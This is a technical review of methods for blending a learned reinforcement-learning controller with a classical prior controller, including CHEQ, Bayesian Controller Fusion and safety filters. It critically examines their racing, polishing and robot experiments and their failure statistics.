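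The weight also changes one step late. If λ is 1.0 and the critics disagree strongly about a proposal, the machine still executes that proposal in full, and the weight doesn't drop until the next action. A designer could apply the lower weight immediately, but the learner chose the proposal and the critics evaluated it at the old weight, so the controller would need a new proposal and a new evaluation at the lower weight.

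Even after a handover, the learner keeps 20 per cent of the action, which in the small system is enough for the worst learner to cut the safe starting range from |x| < 5 to |x| < 3. But if the minimum were lowered to λ = 0, the learner's proposal would have no effect. The critics could then learn the prior's return and agree on it, and their agreement would restore full weight to a learner whose actions had never been tested.

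A milder version of this problem exists at λ = 0.2, where the outcome depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the critics have plenty of data at that weight and u is just under 0.03, but they have little data at λ = 1.0 and u is 0.15. The weight then alternates between 0.2 and 1.0 at every step, because the rule doesn't limit how fast it can rise. This may partly explain why the weight fluctuated so strongly on the polishing robot. If disagreement rises linearly with the weight, averaging u over ten steps, as the polishing controller did, would bring λ to about 0.6 in this example.

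### Starting up and choosing the limits

The rule can't be trusted at the start of training, because critics that have learned nothing may still agree. New networks often output values close to zero, which could make u small enough to give the learner full control. CHEQ therefore needs a start-up phase:

- For the first 1,000 steps, the learner's proposals are uniformly random, λ varies between 0.2 and 0.3, and no network trains.
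- Training then begins, but λ stays low for another 4,000 steps.
- After these 5,000 steps, out of 1.5 million, the rule starts to set the weight.

The prior supplies at least 70 per cent of every action in the random phase, so the learner can collect varied data with limited risk. Varying λ also provides data on more than one weight, but not on high ones, so the critics' estimates for λ near 1 are still guesses when adaptation starts. Cramer and colleagues found that the weights were spread almost uniformly early in training and gradually moved toward 1, with occasional handovers even late in the run.

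They chose the limits of 0.03 and 0.15 after looking at the range of u in one training run. The same limits worked with 1 and with 20 updates per step. Lowering the upper limit gave fewer failures and a slightly lower final return, and they describe CHEQ as generally robust to such changes. But the procedure bases the limits only on the usual values of u on one track, not on any level of risk.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) sets its threshold more systematically. It measures a trained agent's uncertainty in situations like those in training, then sets the threshold so that only familiar choices pass. A CHEQ designer could set the upper limit the same way, for example at the 99th percentile of u on the training track. However, disagreement tends to fall during training, so a limit taken from the end of one run could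 keep the learner's weight low for much of the next.

### Other signals of confidence

Cheng and colleagues use the temporal-difference error, which is how far a critic's prediction at one step misses the reward plus the discounted prediction at the next:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

With the learner's weight on the left, their rule is

λ = 1 / (1 + A(1 − e^(−C|δ|))),

where A and C are settings. The error at the current step depends on the next state, so the controller uses the error from the previous step and assumes that neighbouring states have similar errors. Cramer and colleagues used A = 7 in their comparison, which means that the learner always keeps at least one eighth of the action.

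This error measures whether one critic's predictions are consistent from step to step, but consistent predictions can still be wrong. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s toward a bend that it can't take at that speed. It earns a reward of 0.1 per step, and the critic values every state on the approach at 10. Then δ = 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the learner has full control until the crash. A critic can also have large errors even when its estimates are right on average. If a gust decides whether the return is 0 or 10, a correct estimate of 5 is off by 5 every time, and with C = 0.02 the learner's weight falls to 0.6. Rana and colleagues add that the error is noisy in practice and can make training unstable.

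Their own method, Bayesian Controller Fusion, treats each controller's output as a bell curve over actions and multiplies the two curves. The centre of the product is the blended action with

λ = σ²(prior) / (σ²(prior) + σ²(learner)),

where σ is the width of each curve. If the prior's width is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.6, λ is 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2. The controller then draws the action from the product, whose width is √λ times the learner's. At λ = 0.2 that is 45 per cent of the learner's exploration noise, compared with 20 per cent when CHEQ blends a sampled proposal at the same weight.

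The learner's width comes from an ensemble of policies. Its square is the average variance of the individual policies plus the variance of their mean actions. Only the second term measures disagreement. The first includes the noise that SAC adds on purpose to explore, so that noise also counts as uncertainty. Policies can also disagree for harmless reasons. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each may work well, but the spread is large and their average action points at the obstacle. Two equally good routes would not cause critics to disagree.

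The prior's width is harder to interpret. Rana and colleagues add simulated sensor noise to the state and measure how much the prior's action varies. This shows how sensitive the prior is to noise, not how good its actions are. A prior that always outputs the same wrong action would have a width of zero and leave the learner no influence. To prevent this, the designer sets a minimum width, which largely determines the balance between prior and learner. In Cramer and colleagues' racing comparison, the minimum was 6.0. If the prior is at that minimum and the learner's width is 1, the learner's weight is 36/37, or about 0.97.

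*PRISM* (2026) multiplies bell curves in the same way, so an uncertain prior has less influence, but it uses the product only to suggest candidate action sequences to a planner. A learned model predicts where each sequence leads and scores the result by its distance from the goal, so the planner can still choose a better candidate over a confident but bad suggestion.

Dropout can measure disagreement with less computation, using the spread of one network's outputs over several runs. According to Cramer and colleagues, *Residual Reactive Navigation* (2020) used this spread to choose between a prior with a learned correction and the prior alone. The spread depends on the dropout rate as well as the data, so its limits must be calibrated separately.

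In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble for highway driving and used its uncertainty to decide whether an action was safe. The agent in the work on intersections computes the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) for each action on a finite list and discards any action whose ratio is too high. It then takes the remaining action with the highest mean, or a fixed fallback action if none remains. Suppose three actions have means of 10, 8 and 6 and standard deviations of 3, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent rejects the first action and chooses the one with a mean of 8. CHEQ cannot switch to the next-best action in this way, because it evaluates a single proposed action and can only change the weight given to that action. The intersection agent applies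 its criterion only after training, so the criterion does not prevent failures during training.

Time schedules need no measurement. A schedule such as λ = t/T raises the learner's weight from 0 to 1 over T steps, and at any given step the weight is the same in every state. The schedule is simple and predictable, but it gives the learner the same weight on a bend it has practised a thousand times as on one it has never practised. Rana and colleagues object that after a complete switch to the learner, the prior can no longer help when exploration reaches new states.

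Some newer methods measure confidence in other ways:

- *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) blends several policies, each trained in simulation for a different version of the system. It adjusts their weights online to reduce the error in predicting the real system's next state. This resembles multiple-model adaptive control, which also inspired the rule of Cheng and colleagues. The method comes with a guarantee about prediction error, but the paper notes that this "does not directly imply closed-loop stability".
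- Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026), in *CADENT*, weigh a teacher's guidance against the learner's own experience separately for each state and action. They report 40 to 60 per cent better sample efficiency than earlier methods, which is evidence about learning speed and not about safety.

### When the critics agree on a bad outcome

Low disagreement shows that the critics can predict an outcome, whether it is good or bad. If all five critics value the learner's action at −1, u is zero and the next weight is 1.0, even if the prior's action is worth 10. Repeated failure can produce this agreement, because a learner that has crashed in the same bend hundreds of times has given the critics plenty of data about crashing there.

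CHEQ partly avoids this because training moves the actor away from low-value proposals. At λ = 1 the learner could in principle copy the prior, so a fully trained learner should do no worse than the prior. The danger is greatest before the actor has improved, or when it is stuck on a poor action that small changes don't improve.

The obvious alternative is to compare the two actions' values and execute the better one. This fails in the opposite case, when the critics know little about the learner's action and overestimate it. The table compares the two rules when the prior's action is worth 10 and the comparison uses the critics' mean:

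| Critics' values for the learner's action | Mean | u | CHEQ's next λ | Action chosen by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | Learner's |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | Prior's |
| 6, 8, 10, 12, 24 | 12 | 6.3 | 0.2 | Learner's |
| −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | Prior's |

In the third row, one very optimistic critic is responsible for the high mean. A more cautious comparison would subtract, say, twice the disagreement from the mean. The third action would then score −0.6, below the prior's action, and only the action in the first row would be chosen over the prior's. But a learner whose actions are never chosen collects no data on them, so the uncertainty about them never falls. Keeping a minimum weight on the learner, as CHEQ does, would avoid this.

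CHEQ's critics take the weight as an input, so they already provide most of what such a comparison needs. The controller could evaluate the learner's proposals for λ = 0.2 and λ = 1.0 and raise the weight only if λ = 1.0 has the better cautious value. This might have helped on the polishing robot, where higher weights brought no improvement. Cramer and colleagues did not test this idea, and it would rely on CHEQ's assumption that the weight stays constant.

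### Choosing by value

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, use the direct comparison for robot tasks. Their prior is a behaviour-cloned network, not a classical controller. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher Q-value, which makes λ either 0 or 1. The critic's target uses the same choice:

y = r + γ max[Q(s′, prior's action), Q(s′, learner's action)].

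The Q-values therefore estimate returns for a robot that keeps choosing between the two policies, as it does during training. The method also needs no limits on u and no schedule. Early in training the prior can supply useful actions, and the learner takes over wherever its actions have higher estimated values.

But the robot may never try a good action. Suppose the learner proposes an action that is truly worth 12, but the critic initially values it at 5, below the prior's 10. The robot doesn't execute it, and if the critic stores each value separately, the estimate never changes. Hu and colleagues offer a soft version that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(kQ). With k = 1 and values of 10 and 9, the action valued at 10 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)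 also describes the soft version as a way to prevent local optima.

Hu and colleagues found that the soft version worked better when the learner received measured states but was not essential with camera images. They suggest that updating one value in an image network also changes many others, so good actions are less likely to stay undiscovered. The soft version has a drawback for machines that can be damaged, because it sometimes executes the action with the lower critic value.

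Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, train a separate network to output the weight for each state. It learns the λ that maximises

Q(s, (1 − λ) × prior's action + λ × learner's action),

using the lower of two critics' values. Unlike a switch, this can find a blend that is better than either action. If the prior outputs 0.2, the learner outputs 1.0 and the best action is 0.6, the best weight is 0.5. The prior is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead with an estimated model and rejects plans that break the limits. Before training on the real system, Tian and colleagues train the weight network to output values near zero for the learner in every state.

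They argue that the learner's weight stays low in rarely visited states because those states seldom appear in the training batches. This holds if the program stores a separate weight for each state. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on common states can also raise the weight in rare ones. The method has no measure of uncertainty to detect this.

Tian and colleagues also bound the difference in return between the hybrid and the prior alone. The bound is proportional to the learner's weight λ in the current state, but the return also depends on later weights. If λ is 0 now and 1 at the next step, the bound is zero even though the returns may differ greatly. A valid bound would need to account for the weights in every state the system may reach. The published bound also grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it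 would be too loose for most practical uses.

### Requiring progress toward a goal

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, let the learner act only when the critic's value rises. Their method is for tasks with a goal, such as bringing a pendulum upright, where the reward is zero at the goal and negative elsewhere. Values are then negative and should rise toward zero as the system approaches the goal, so the negated critic's value should fall, like a Lyapunov function.

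At each step, the algorithm looks for a critic update that makes the current state's value exceed that of the last accepted state by at least a fixed margin and keeps the values between two limits that depend on the distance from the goal. If such an update exists, the algorithm accepts it and the learner acts. Otherwise the prior usually acts, but the learner still acts with a small probability that shrinks over time. Osinenko and colleagues prove that if the prior reaches the goal from every starting state with at least a given probability, so does the hybrid.

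*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies the idea after training, when the learner and critic no longer change. The learner acts if the current value beats the best accepted value so far by the margin. Otherwise, it acts with probability p × dᵗ at step t, where d is below 1. This needs no optimisation at each step and no model of the system, so it is much easier to add to an existing controller.

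The guarantee holds because the learner can take only a limited number of steps. Suppose the value starts at −50, the program caps it at 0 and the margin is 0.5. The value can then beat its previous best at most 100 times. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.99, the random rule allows the learner at most 50 further steps on average. An earlier version, *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), states that only the prior acts after some finite time. Because the prior reaches the goal from wherever it takes over, the hybrid does too.

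This argument holds even if the critic is useless, as long as its values are capped. That makes the result robust but limits what we can conclude from it, because a rise in the critic's value doesn't prove that the system has moved closer to the goal. The rule also never compares the learner with the prior, so it may return control to the prior while the learner is doing better.

This method suits a task that ends at a goal better than one that continues indefinitely. A racing car at a steady speed has a roughly constant value, so the learner would soon stop qualifying however well it drove. A designer can keep the learner acting for longer by choosing p and d close to 1. With p = 1 and d = 0.9999, the random rule still lets the learner act with a probability of about 90 per cent at step 1,000. The guarantee that the system eventually reaches its goal still holds, but it is of little use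 for a task that lasts 1,000 steps. Malaniya and colleagues also prove bounds on the distance from the goal and the time to settle, under a stronger assumption about the prior.

They state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of limits on states or actions. They also assume that the prior reaches the goal from every state, which is demanding. The prior in the small system does so only from |x| below 5. If the learner acts for a single step at x = 4 and outputs +1, the state moves to 5.8, and the prior can't bring it back even with full control from then on.

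## Training and testing: what the racing and robot experiments show

None of these rules for setting λ comes with a proof that the learner will stay within its limits, so the case for them rests on experiments. A useful experiment records:

- the number of training failures in each run, along with the number of episodes and steps, because an average can hide one very bad run
- the final return, and whether the hybrid or the learner alone earned it
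- the distribution of λ during training
- the return and failures in conditions that the learner never trained on, for the hybrid and for the prior alone

The other results are hard to interpret without the distribution of λ. If λ stays near 0.05, a clean record mostly shows that the prior is safe. The return is also hard to interpret without knowing which controller earned it. Cramer and colleagues plot the return of the whole hybrid, whereas Rana and colleagues plot that of the learner without its prior, so their learning curves aren't comparable.

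### The racing comparison

CHEQ's racing simulator includes tyre slip, and a high return requires driving close to the limit of grip. Cramer and colleagues trained each method on the same track with ten random seeds. An episode ends in failure if the car's centre of mass leaves the track. Every 20 episodes, they tested the hybrid without exploration noise.

The experiments also included SAC with λ fixed at 0.5 and at 0.7, to test whether adapting the weight helps. The higher weight gave a better return but more failures. CHEQ with one update per step reached about the same final return as plain SAC, with far fewer failures. SAC with λ fixed at 0.5 arguably failed even less often than this version of CHEQ, but its return was much lower. A designer who cares mainly about failures and can accept slow driving would therefore have little reason to prefer this version of CHEQ to a fixed weight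 of 0.5.

CHEQ also has five critics, while the fixed-weight learners use ordinary SAC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight. Running CHEQ with λ held at 0.5 would separate the effect of the weight from that of the critics.

Faster learning also reduces failures. REDQ, which has no prior but makes 20 updates per step, failed far less often than SAC, presumably because it spent less of its training driving badly. REDQ is therefore the best baseline for measuring what the prior adds to CHEQ at 20 updates per step. CHEQ performed well from the start and failed less often than REDQ. It averaged fewer than 20 failures per run, or less than one per 75,000 steps, though the prior alone had none.

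CHEQ with one update per step learned about as fast as CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion (BCF) and reached a similar return, with considerably fewer failures. However, CORE and BCF ran at settings that keep λ close to 1, so one would expect them to fail often. Cramer and colleagues also plotted return against failures for the other settings they tried, and CHEQ again did best. This is stronger evidence than the main comparison.

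In the test on new conditions, the ten trained learners from each method drove ten new tracks. CHEQ drove notably faster than the prior and rarely failed, while the other learning methods failed often.

### What a hundred runs can establish

The main text gives five failures in 100 runs for CHEQ with 20 updates, but the appendix mentions only two. The table shows approximate 95 per cent intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, for the underlying failure rate:

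| Controller | Failures in 100 runs | Compatible failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| CHEQ, 1 update per step | 3 | 1 to 8 per cent |
| CHEQ, 20 updates per step (main text) | 5 | 2 to 11 per cent |
| CHEQ, 20 updates per step (appendix) | 2 | 1 to 7 per cent |
| Prior alone | 0 | 0 to 4 per cent |

All the intervals overlap, so these results don't show which version of CHEQ is safer. A test would need about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 3 and 5 per cent.

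The evidence that CHEQ fails more often than the prior is somewhat better, but its strength depends on whether CHEQ failed five times or two. If CHEQ and the prior were equally likely to fail, the chance that all the failures would be CHEQ's is about 3 per cent with five failures and 25 per cent with two.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but runs that share a track or a trained learner are not. If all five failures happened on one track with an awkward bend, we would need to know what share of new tracks have such a bend. Finding one such track among ten is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. Cramer and colleagues show where one failure happened but do not report how many happened on each track.

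The prior's result is even less certain than the table suggests. The prior has no random seeds and always gives the same action in the same state. Unless the starting conditions varied, it would drive a given track identically every time, and its 100 runs would amount to only ten distinct runs. No failures in ten runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

Testing on additional tracks would help more than repeating runs on the same ones. A controller would have to complete about 300 independently chosen tracks without a failure to support the claim that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of tracks.

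### Polishing in simulation

Cramer and colleagues next applied CHEQ to polishing. A seven-jointed robot arm moves a non-rotating tool over a 3D-printed bridge. Removing material evenly requires a constant force and speed, with targets of 5 N and 0.05 m/s. The learner outputs three numbers per step in racing and 13 in polishing: six for the tool's next position and orientation, six for stiffness and one for damping. Stiffness and damping determine how the arm gives way on contact, much like a spring and a shock absorber.

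The prior follows the path with fixed stiffness and damping, which Cramer and colleagues deliberately left untuned. Before training, they checked whether varying these settings along the path would help. They tuned one set of values for the whole path over 500 simulated episodes, then tuned separate values for each of five sections. The separate values reduced the errors at the steep ends of the bridge, so a learner that adjusts stiffness and damping continuously could also improve on fixed values.

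An episode counts as a failure if any of these limits is broken:

- the tool stays within a box measuring 10 by 80 by 20 cm
- its orientation stays within a set range, which is 10 degrees either way for two of the three angles
- its speed stays below 0.5 m/s
- the contact force stays below 25 N
- the tool touches nothing when it is less than 1 cm above the table

The speed limit is ten times the target speed, and the force limit is five times the target force. The tool could press four times as hard as intended without a failure, so a low failure count is no evidence of good polishing. The episode also ends only after a limit has been broken, so ending it doesn't prevent the violation.

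CHEQ averaged 56 failures over ten simulated runs. SAC without the limits learned the task but had more than 6,000 failures, counting only the first violation in each episode. The difference is a factor of about 107, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than to the three that Cramer and colleagues report.

The comparison is also uneven. The unrestricted SAC learner carried on after a violation and probably received no penalty, since the penalty was applied when an episode ended early. It also had two critics, while CHEQ had five, and its learning rate was a third of CHEQ's. The result is a good reason not to train this version of SAC on a real arm, but it shows little about how much the adaptive weight contributed.

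SAC with the same limits as CHEQ is a fairer comparison, and it never learned the task properly. In the first 300,000 steps it covered less than half of the path, because its random movements kept ending episodes early. From the start of training, CHEQ's prior could guide the tool along the whole path, which also helped the learner reach parts of the task it would otherwise rarely have seen. By the end of training, λ had risen to 1, and CHEQ kept closer to the target force and speed than the tuned controller with fixed settings.

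CHEQ averaged 56 violations, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of it as learning "while adhering to safety constraints". The introduction's statement that CHEQ "cannot provide theoretical safety guarantees" is more accurate.

### Eight hours on a real arm

Cramer and colleagues then trained CHEQ from scratch on the real arm. After eight hours and 250,000 steps, it polished well and had failed five times. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, so there were at least 1,667 of them, and at most 0.3 per cent failed.

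This is an impressive result for a learner that started with no experience on a physical machine. But Cramer and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training, so it is safest to treat the result as one run. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, five failures in one run are consistent with a long-run average of about 2 to 12 per run.

The evidence on polishing quality is more limited. A plot shows force and speed staying smooth and close to their targets, but the paper gives no average errors to compare with other controllers. The reward was also more lenient than in simulation. A speed error of up to 0.03 m/s, or 60 per cent of the target speed, still earned some reward, compared with a limit of 0.01 m/s in simulation.

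On the real arm, CHEQ was compared only with the untuned prior. Its return reportedly passed the prior's after 6,500 steps, but under the published settings the learner acts at random and no network trains for the first 15,000 steps, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The final controller may well be better than the untuned prior, but it could have been compared with a tuned one. In simulation, ordinary tuning improved the fixed controller considerably in 500 episodes, less than a third of the number CHEQ used on the arm.

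When the arm was polishing well, the learner's weight was around 0.2, the lowest value CHEQ allows. A fixed weight of 0.2 might therefore have worked just as well. Cramer and colleagues argue that adaptive weighting still makes training easier and that the best fixed weight is hard to know in advance. Both arguments are reasonable, but the team did not test a fixed weight on the arm.

Much of the work on hardware went into problems that the simulator didn't have:

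- The arm could manage only 20 control steps per second, compared with 50 in simulation. The controller waited 33 milliseconds after each action before measuring the result, because an earlier measurement might miss the action's effect.
- Training ran in a separate process so that network updates would not slow down control.
- The force sensor drifted and picked up noise from the arm's own movement. A low-pass filter removed some of the noise.
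- The chatter caused by the fluctuating λ added to the sensor noise. Besides averaging the uncertainty, Cramer and colleagues increased the ensemble from five critics to ten.

They also had to choose new limits for the disagreement u. Episodes on the arm had fewer steps, so returns were lower and the critics' value estimates were closer together. The limits went from 0.02 and 0.2 in simulation to 0.015 and 0.1 on the arm. The appendix says they raised the upper limit to make exploration safer, but the numbers show that they lowered it. A builder should follow the numbers, because raising the upper limit would give the learner more control at the same level of disagreement.

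### Training in simulation and testing on real robots

Rana and colleagues also used real robots, but they trained BCF only in simulation, with ten random seeds, and then ran it on the robots without further learning. These tests are therefore evidence about how the trained controller copes with the real world, not about the safety of training on hardware.

In one task, a mobile robot had to drive to a goal past obstacles. The prior steers toward the goal and away from anything the robot's laser scanner detects, but it tends to make the robot oscillate in narrow gaps. In the other task, a robot arm had to reach a target while keeping its "manipulability" high. Manipulability measures how easily the arm can move its hand in any direction from its current posture. The prior for this task moves the hand in a straight line and ignores manipulability.

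| Test | Prior alone | Learner alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, new arena: path efficiency (best possible is 1) | 0.273 | 0.780 | 0.909 |
| Real driving: time on each of two routes | 274 s and 277 s | Collided on both | 135 s and 117 s |
| Simulated reaching, new region: success | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Real reaching: success | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |
| Real reaching: average manipulability | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.084 |

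In the simulated arenas used for training, the hybrid controller and the learner alone both had a path efficiency of 0.958, so the prior did no harm where the learner already performed well. The prior did help in unfamiliar conditions.

The real driving test is encouraging but very small. The hybrid took about half as long as the prior on both routes and was faster than a tuned standard navigation program. It had no collisions in two runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 66 per cent.

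The reaching test provides stronger evidence. Rana and colleagues do not give the number of trials, but the percentages match 55 successes out of 56 for the hybrid and 44 out of 56 for the learner alone. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the hybrid was almost certainly more reliable than the learner. It was no more reliable than the prior, although Rana and colleagues claim that it surpassed both. Its advantage over the prior was 33 per cent higher manipulability.

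The evidence on safety during training comes from simulation. With a fixed start and goal, BCF completed training without a collision, while the other methods that used a prior had several. In another experiment, Rana and colleagues moved the robot to a new arena after 390,000 steps. The learner's uncertainty rose and performance fell toward the prior's level. As training continued, uncertainty fell again and performance recovered. This is a good test for any adaptive method because it shows whether control returns to the prior when conditions change. Changing the track partway through training could test CHEQ in the same way.

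Rana and colleagues also replaced the driving prior with one that heads straight for the goal and cannot avoid obstacles. This prior was prone to collisions, but it still helped the learner, which eventually did much better than the prior. So faster learning with a prior is not evidence that the prior is safe. A prior that acted at random gave no benefit, and the learner failed to learn in the time available.

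### Who runs the comparison

The ranking of these methods depends on the experiment. In Rana and colleagues' driving task, BCF improved on the prior by 116 per cent and CORE by 42 per cent. CORE did not learn the reaching task. In Cramer and colleagues' racing task, both methods learned well, and the main difference was that CHEQ had fewer failures. Each team chose the tasks, ran the other methods itself, and found that its own method was best.

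Neither team was necessarily unfair, but tuning matters a great deal here. In the driving task, BCF worked when the prior's minimum width was between 0.5 and 1, and the learner failed to learn with larger values. In racing, BCF trained stably and reached a high return with a width of 6.0. A baseline that uses settings from another task could easily look much worse than it is.

CHEQ's racing and polishing results come from the same institute, and there appears to be no published independent replication of either. A replication would be most useful if it included a fixed weight near 0.2, a simple schedule and a tuned prior, and reported failures for every seed.

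*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) provides relevant evidence, though it doesn't test CHEQ directly. It compares ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 15 policies on simulated laboratory tasks. Ensembles succeeded more often than a single policy, but 15 policies did significantly worse than 10 at inserting a vial. *SAFE-CHEM* suggests that larger ensembles produced smaller movements and ran out of time. A hybrid could fail in the same way without breaking any limit, so testers should count unfinished tasks as well as violations.

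*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight by estimated risk and includes training on a physical cart-pole. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) switches fully to the prior when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches a budget. It reports better safety and performance than other safe-exploration methods on simulated benchmarks, and also includes hardware tests.

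Wendl and colleagues prove that their method stays within the budget with high probability throughout training. Their assumptions include a reliable estimate of the model's uncertainty and a prior that already satisfies the constraint. But the budget applies to the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted, so individual episodes can still break a limit unless the budget is zero. A fair comparison with CHEQ would therefore have to count each method's violations in each episode.

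## Adding a safety layer that does not depend on the learner

CHEQ's weight responds to a lack of data rather than to danger. It also drops one step late and never falls below 0.2. A safety guarantee therefore has to come from a mechanism that works even if the learner and its critics are wrong.

Such a mechanism needs a model that predicts the next state to within a known error, a set of states inside the limits where the prior can keep the system, and a check before each action that the action won't take the system out of that set. The small system shows how these fit together. Add an unknown term w to its equation,

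next x = 1.2x + u + w,

and suppose that w, which covers both disturbances and model errors, stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Under the prior's strongest push, a positive x moves to at most 1.2x − 0.8, which is no larger than x as long as x is at most 4. The prior can therefore keep |x| at or below 4. A filter that executes a proposed action a when |1.2x + a| ≤ 3.8, and the prior's action otherwise, keeps the system in this range whatever the learner proposes.

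The guarantee holds only if w stays within its assumed bound. If w stays at 0.3, the state moves from 4 to 4.1, then 4.22, and keeps rising, even with the prior in full control. The source of such a bound depends on the model. Schoellig and colleagues list linear regression as able to support robust constraint satisfaction, while Bayesian regression on a fixed set of functions gives probabilistic or worst-case bounds but is overconfident if the functions don't fit the system.

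### Simplex, barrier functions and predictive filters

| Design | Condition checked | Action substituted | Assumption that carries the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The state is far enough inside a set that the prior can hold | The prior's action | The prior holds the set, and one learner action can't carry the state out of it |
| Control barrier function | The action doesn't shrink the safety margin too quickly | The permitted action closest to the proposal | The model is accurate, and every state in the safe set has a permitted action |
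| Predictive safety filter | After the action, a fallback can still reach a known safe set within the limits | The fallback's action, or the closest action that passes | The prediction error has a bound, and a controller can hold the final set indefinitely |

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (2001) pairs a complex controller with a simple one that an engineer can verify. Phan and colleagues published a version for neural-network controllers in 2020. Cao, Sha and colleagues use the margin 1 − sᵀPs, where P comes from the prior's Lyapunov function. The margin is 1 at the target and 0 at the edge of the set. The learner acts while the margin is above a threshold, and the prior acts otherwise.

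Because this check uses only the state, the threshold has to allow for one bad action. In the small system without disturbances, the margin is 1 − x²/25. The worst learner action takes x to 1.2x + 1, which stays below 5 only if x is below 3.33. The controller therefore has to switch to the prior when the margin falls to about 0.56. With a threshold of zero, the learner could push x past 5 before the prior took over.

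A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) × h(current state),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Take h = 4 − x for the upper limit and c = 0.5. At x = 3, h is 1 and may fall to 0.5, so the next state may be at most 3.5 and the action at most −0.1. If the learner proposes 0.6, the filter executes −0.1, which is a much gentler correction than the prior's −1.

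But h can't simply be the distance to a stated limit. With a limit of 8 and h = 8 − x, the filter still finds a permitted action at x = 6, although no controller can keep x within the limit from there. At x = 7.5, the filter requires an action of −1.25, which the actuator can't supply. Finding a valid h is therefore most of the work of building the filter, and Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that it gets much harder with more state variables.

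A predictive filter simulates the prior further ahead. Suppose the learner proposes +1 at x = 3, which would take the state to 4.6. From there the prior needs 13 steps to bring x into the region where x halves at every step. A filter that simulates 20 steps accepts the proposal, while one that simulates 10 steps rejects it even though it is safe. A longer simulation avoids some unnecessary overrides, but it takes more computation and gives model errors more time to accumulate.

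### How overrides affect learning

In the disturbed system at x = 4, the filter passes only the action −1. Proposals of −0.5, 0 and 1 therefore all result in −1 being executed, and on average they lead to the same reward and next state. A critic trained on proposals learns the same value for all of them, so its values can't help the actor choose between them. A critic trained on executed actions has data from this state only on −1.

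Cao and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the actor's gradient, which by the chain rule contains the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. When the filter substitutes the prior's action, small changes to the proposal do not affect the executed action, so this derivative is zero.

Projecting onto the nearest permitted action, as a barrier function does, only partly solves this. Yun and colleagues make the projection differentiable and train the policy through it. But in the small system, where the action is a single number, proposals of 0.6 and 1 at x = 3 both become −0.1, so the derivative is still zero. With several action dimensions, the gradient still passes through in the directions that the constraint doesn't block.

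Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not lower the best performance a learner can reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment and show that

- the system stays safe during training, whatever the learner proposes
- an algorithm that converges in ordinary stationary environments also converges in the filtered one
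- the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

The last result holds because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns its full return. No other policy can earn more, because the filter prevents every unsafe action.

The conditions are strict. The filter must be perfect, meaning it overrides an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. Training episodes must start in that set, the dynamics and reward must not change over time, and the reward must be bounded. A filter that protects a smaller set can lower the best return. For example, if the reward is highest at x = 3 and the filter keeps |x| below 2, the learner can't reach the highest reward.

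The theorem also concerns the end result, not the speed of learning. It preserves any convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, but deep actor-critic methods generally have none. Such a method can therefore learn slowly or fail to converge under a filter without contradicting the theorem.

The experiments by Oh and colleagues used a simulated car in two tasks, with five random seeds. In one task the car drives to a goal past pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square wall. They tested two filters, both built on a fallback policy that they trained in the simulator:

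- The filter that simulated the fallback before each action had no violations. A stopped car is safe, which provides the final safe set.
- The filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety had some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline.

Final returns under both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines. In the circling task, training with the simulating filter also converged faster, probably because the car spent less time on actions that would have driven it into the wall. These results are good evidence that filtering need not reduce performance. However, the simulating filter predicted with the training environment's own simulator, and on a physical car it would need a margin for model error.

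### AutoSafe's smooth weight and hard switch

Cao and colleagues propose a design called AutoSafe that reduces the learner's weight before a filter has to intervene. They write λ for the prior's share. With λ as the learner's share, their rule is

λ = (1 − e^(−pm)) / (1 − e^(−p)),

where m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at the switching boundary. The setting p, which a small network output chooses for each state, lies between 1 and 25. At m = 0.1 the learner has 15 per cent of the action if p is 1, and 92 per cent if p is 25. At m = 0 the prior has full control, as in Simplex.

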